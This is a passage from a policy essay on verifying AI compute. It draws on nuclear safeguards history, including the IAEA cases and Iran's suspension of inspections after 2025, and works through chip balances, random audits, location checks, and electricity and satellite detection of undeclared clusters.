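| Iran | Almost two decades of enrichment work | An opposition group exposed two sites in 2002; Iran gave a fuller account in 2003 | The board found a breach in 2005, and UN sanctions began in December 2006 |

South Africa's cooperation helped inspectors most. The country gave them operating records, access to sites and interviews with staff, well beyond what its agreement required. In 1992 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. But South Africa had already given up its weapons, so it had little to lose by being honest. The end of apartheid also did far more than nuclear disclosure to improve its foreign relations.

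South Korea disclosed its experiments while preparing its first declarations under the Additional Protocol, which suggests that a wider duty to report can prompt a confession. The board was lenient, but the experiments involved only about a fifth of a gram of uranium, and South Korea was an American ally. It isn't clear that the board would have been as lenient with a rival of the United States.

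Iran's disclosure in 2003 came after its nuclear work had been exposed, and it left out work on a more advanced centrifuge that inspectors learned about soon afterwards. Iran also wanted to keep enriching uranium, while the other three countries gave up the work they had disclosed. The comparison therefore can't show whether countries were rewarded for being candid or for stopping. A developer that reports a run usually wants to continue it, so its position is closer to Iran's than to South Africa's.

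Libya received benefits for several years after it disarmed. But in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry cited the air campaign against Libya as proof that disarming had left the country open to attack. The campaign was a response to the Libyan government's violence against an uprising, not to its former weapons programme. Still, the governments that rewarded Libya in 2004 had not promised to protect it later. A developer that trusts today's regulator faces a milder form of this risk.

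### Iran after the strikes of 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law enacted in July, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

Iranian officials and state media also claimed that information from inspections had reached Israel, and that a critical IAEA report had prepared the way for the attack. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that nobody could believe a report had caused the war, and that little in the report was new. Iran has not publicly proved that inspectors leaked information. The locations of the main sites had been public for years, so the attackers didn't need inspectors to find them, but finer details could still have been misused.

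Iran still raises the issue. In a recent letter to the agency, it stressed that information on its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Iran also used the letter to complain about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the programme.

As of mid-November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says that talks on monitoring can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks, and that it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit.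 Iran's ambassador argues that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blames the victim rather than the aggressor, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

The agency's last figure for Iran's most sensitive stock is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not seen it for about a year and a half. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. If they return, they will have to establish a new opening stock because they can't resume the old balance.

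A developer may worry about who else will see where its chips are, though it doesn't expect an air strike. A detailed register would be useful to thieves, saboteurs and foreign intelligence services. A firewall in domestic law can limit how a government uses its own data, but it can't bind a foreign state. An international register should therefore hold exact addresses only where inspectors need them.

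### What countries get in return for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for inspection. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Under Article III, suppliers may send nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply. A country that wants reactors and fuel from abroad therefore has a reason to let inspectors in.

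Access to advanced chips could play that part for compute if suppliers sold only to owners that declare their chip holdings and accept inspections. The American Validated End-User scheme already does something similar for approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Chips age quickly, so owners have to keep buying new ones, and the threat of losing access would remain strong.

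In the first numerical example, with a $1 million fine, filing cost a developer about $47 million more than silence. To offset that difference, a benefit available only to developers that file would have to be worth at least $47 million, which would rent a cluster of 25,000 chips for about 39 days at the earlier rental price. Early access to a new generation of chips could plausibly be worth more.

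The exchange rewards taking part rather than declaring everything, and Iraq showed that a country can accept inspections while hiding a second programme. Like the American export rules, the exchange also has little influence over anyone with their own supply of chips.

Countries may also object if the rules are unequal. Under the treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to make available for inspection, while all other parties must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. A compute agreement that allowed inspections of data centres in Malaysia but not in Texas would invite the same objection.

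### A balance for chips

The nuclear equation, with small changes, also works for chips. Suppose suppliers have sold 100,000 advanced chips to buyers in one country, and officials ask the owners to account for them.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold | 100,000 |
| Declared in use | 82,000 |
| Scrapped | 3,000 |
| In transit | 5,000 |
| Missing | 10,000 |

To judge whether 10,000 missing chips matter, officials need to know how much computation they could perform. The earlier examples assumed that each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. At that speed, the 10,000 chips together would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

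A regulator could define a significant quantity of chips as the number needed to reach the reporting threshold in 100 days. At this speed, that is about 2,900 chips for the European threshold of 10^25 and 29,000 for California's threshold of 10^26. The missing 10,000 chips are therefore more than three significant quantities under the European threshold, but about a third of one under California's.

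Inspectors can use the same figures to decide how often to count chips. An annual count would come too late for either threshold. The missing chips could pass the lower threshold 12 times in a year, so a monthly count would suit it, while a count every six months would suit the higher one. During a break in inspections as long as Iran's, 10,000 chips could have completed almost two runs of 10^26.

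Officials also need to question the other entries. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 82,000 would lose about 370 a year, so 3,000 scrapped chips would equal about eight years of failures. The owners may have retired old machines early, but inspectors should ask to see the scrap. If none of it exists, 13,000 chips are missing, and they could perform 10^26 operations in about 220 days.

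A worldwide balance of chips would have much bigger gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how many chips can be traced from public information. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

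At the speed assumed above, a million chips working together could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, though nobody suggests that they are all in one hidden building. The global uncertainty is still about 35 times the significant quantity for California's threshold, much as the measurement error at a large plutonium plant can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. Officials will get more useful results by calculating balances for individual countries or companies, using manufacturers' sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry in which chip makers would report their production and sales to an international body.

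The first count is the hardest because owners have been buying chips for years without declaring them. A balance that started only with new sales would leave out every chip already in use. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, describes a proposed agreement that would begin by locating and tracking a very large share of existing chips.

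### Where chips differ from plutonium

Chips are in some ways easier to inspect than nuclear material. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so counting chips avoids the measurement error that complicates accounting at plutonium plants. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need. Officials can therefore count chips where they are made.

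Most of the other differences make checking reports harder. There are millions of chips, and most belong to private companies that buy, lease and resell them. Owners also keep replacing them with faster ones, so a count of chips can be misleading. If the missing 10,000 were A100s, an older Nvidia model with about a third of an H100's speed, they would need about two and a half years to reach 10^26. Officials should therefore record each chip's model and add up total computing capacity as well as the number of chips.

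A chip's owner also isn't always its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. In September 2026, Epoch AI added separate estimates of which developers use the computing power (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A chip register would similarly need records from cloud providers to show who had rented the chips.

The biggest difference between nuclear safeguards and compute reporting is that most AI computing is harmless. Undeclared weapons-grade uranium in a country that has promised to declare it is strong evidence of a breach, but an undeclared cluster might be serving a shopping website. Nuclear work can also leave traces that inspectors find long afterwards, as they did in North Korea. A chip looks the same whether it trained a dangerous model or did harmless work, so officials have to rely on logs that the owner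 keeps.

For the same reason, a complete count of chips is not enough. The 82,000 declared chips in the example could perform 10^26 operations in about 35 days, far sooner than the missing chips could. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a country can misuse a declared reactor to make undeclared plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registries of chip use in which operators record what each workload was for. It warns that an operator could probably falsify a registry that contains little detail, and suggests keeping enough information to repeat a training run.

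### Random audits

Random audits test whether declared chips exist. Suppose 820 of the 82,000 declared chips, or 1%, aren't where their owners say. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. To detect a shortage of 10% with the same confidence, they would need to check only about 30. The sample size they need depends mainly on the share that is missing, so they would need hardly any more checks in a country with ten times as many chips.

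This works only if the owner can't predict the sample or move chips between sites to match it. Inspectors should therefore choose the sample at the last moment and visit several sites at once.

Inspectors must also test the machines. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe an allegation that the scheme used non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors. They recommend checking the credentials of the staff present, examining labels for tampering and confirming that the equipment runs. A cryptographic key built into a chip can also verify its identity, and is harder to copy than a sticker.

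Inspectors could avoid some travel by asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, and lending a replacement. Recalling 300 chips from the fleet of 82,000 would nearly double the number that owners normally replace in a year, but would affect only about one chip in 270.

A chip can also help confirm its own location. A trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that a network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work for chips in a warehouse, and a determined owner may be able to distort the timing. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee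 unanimously approved a bill to require location checks for exported AI chips.

Staffing limits physical inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Posting two inspectors at each would take 670 to 2,650 people, and the IAEA's entire staff numbered about 2,300 in 2010. Most of those data centres don't train frontier models, so random visits make more sense than permanent posts.

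Cameras and seals can reduce the number of inspection visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that nuclear safeguards use more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A seal on a rack of spare chips would show whether anyone had installed them since the last inspection, but it would be of little use on chips that engineers need to repair or upgrade.

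### What electricity can reveal

Random audits of declared chips can't find undeclared chips, but electricity use can reveal them if enough of them are in one place. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 10,000 missing chips would need 14 megawatts.

Suppose a site declares 8,000 such chips. At full power they need about 11 megawatts, but the electricity company's meter shows a steady 25. The other 14 megawatts could supply the 10,000 missing chips, but they could also supply ordinary servers or bitcoin machines, which draw power just as steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 bitcoin mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Electricity data can therefore help inspectors decide which sites to inspect, but cannot establish whether a site has undeclared chips.

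Satellite images help find large data centres because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. A program that searched such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed those below. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 chips can fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s, and that owners who try to conceal larger sites may also succeed.

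The missing chips in the example are close to that limit. Officials would probably find them if they were all in one ordinary building, but not if their owners had spread them across the country.

### Signs of a missing report

No single check proves that a report is missing, and each warning sign can have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Possible harmless explanation | What officials can do next |
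|---|---|---|
| More chips sold than owners can account for | Warehouse stock or an unrecorded resale | Ask the last known owner for serial numbers |
| Much more electricity used than the declared chips need | Bitcoin mining or ordinary servers | Visit the site |
| A cloud provider reports a large customer that has never filed | The customer runs finished models | Ask for workload logs |
| A strong new model appears without a filing | Efficient training, or changes to another company's model | Ask for budgets and chip reservations |
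| An owner declares an unusual amount of scrap | An early upgrade | Inspect the scrap and disposal records |
| An owner can't produce a declared chip | The chip is under repair | Check the repair record and enlarge the sample |
| Cooling or network equipment goes to an unlisted site | An ordinary data centre | Check planning records, then visit |

The last sign comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which notes that data centre suppliers sell many specialised components besides chips. Employees' tips can supplement any of these signs and are especially valuable for small sites that satellites miss.

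Officials should look for signs of hidden clusters from sources that are independent of each other. Suppose the operators of ten of 1,000 large data centres each hide a reportable cluster. An electricity check flags nine of those ten sites, but also 5% of the others, or about 50. Only about 15% of the flagged sites have a hidden cluster. If officials then apply a second check to the flagged sites, one that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about eight sites with hidden clusters and two or three without them remain flagged. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining suspicions are therefore correct.

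Inspectors then need quick access to the site. In North Korea's case, about two months passed between the request for a special inspection in February 1993 and the board's report to the Security Council. In that time, 10,000 hidden chips could perform 10^25 operations twice. A compute law should therefore let inspectors ask a judge for access within days, and require the owner to preserve its logs from the moment inspectors ask.
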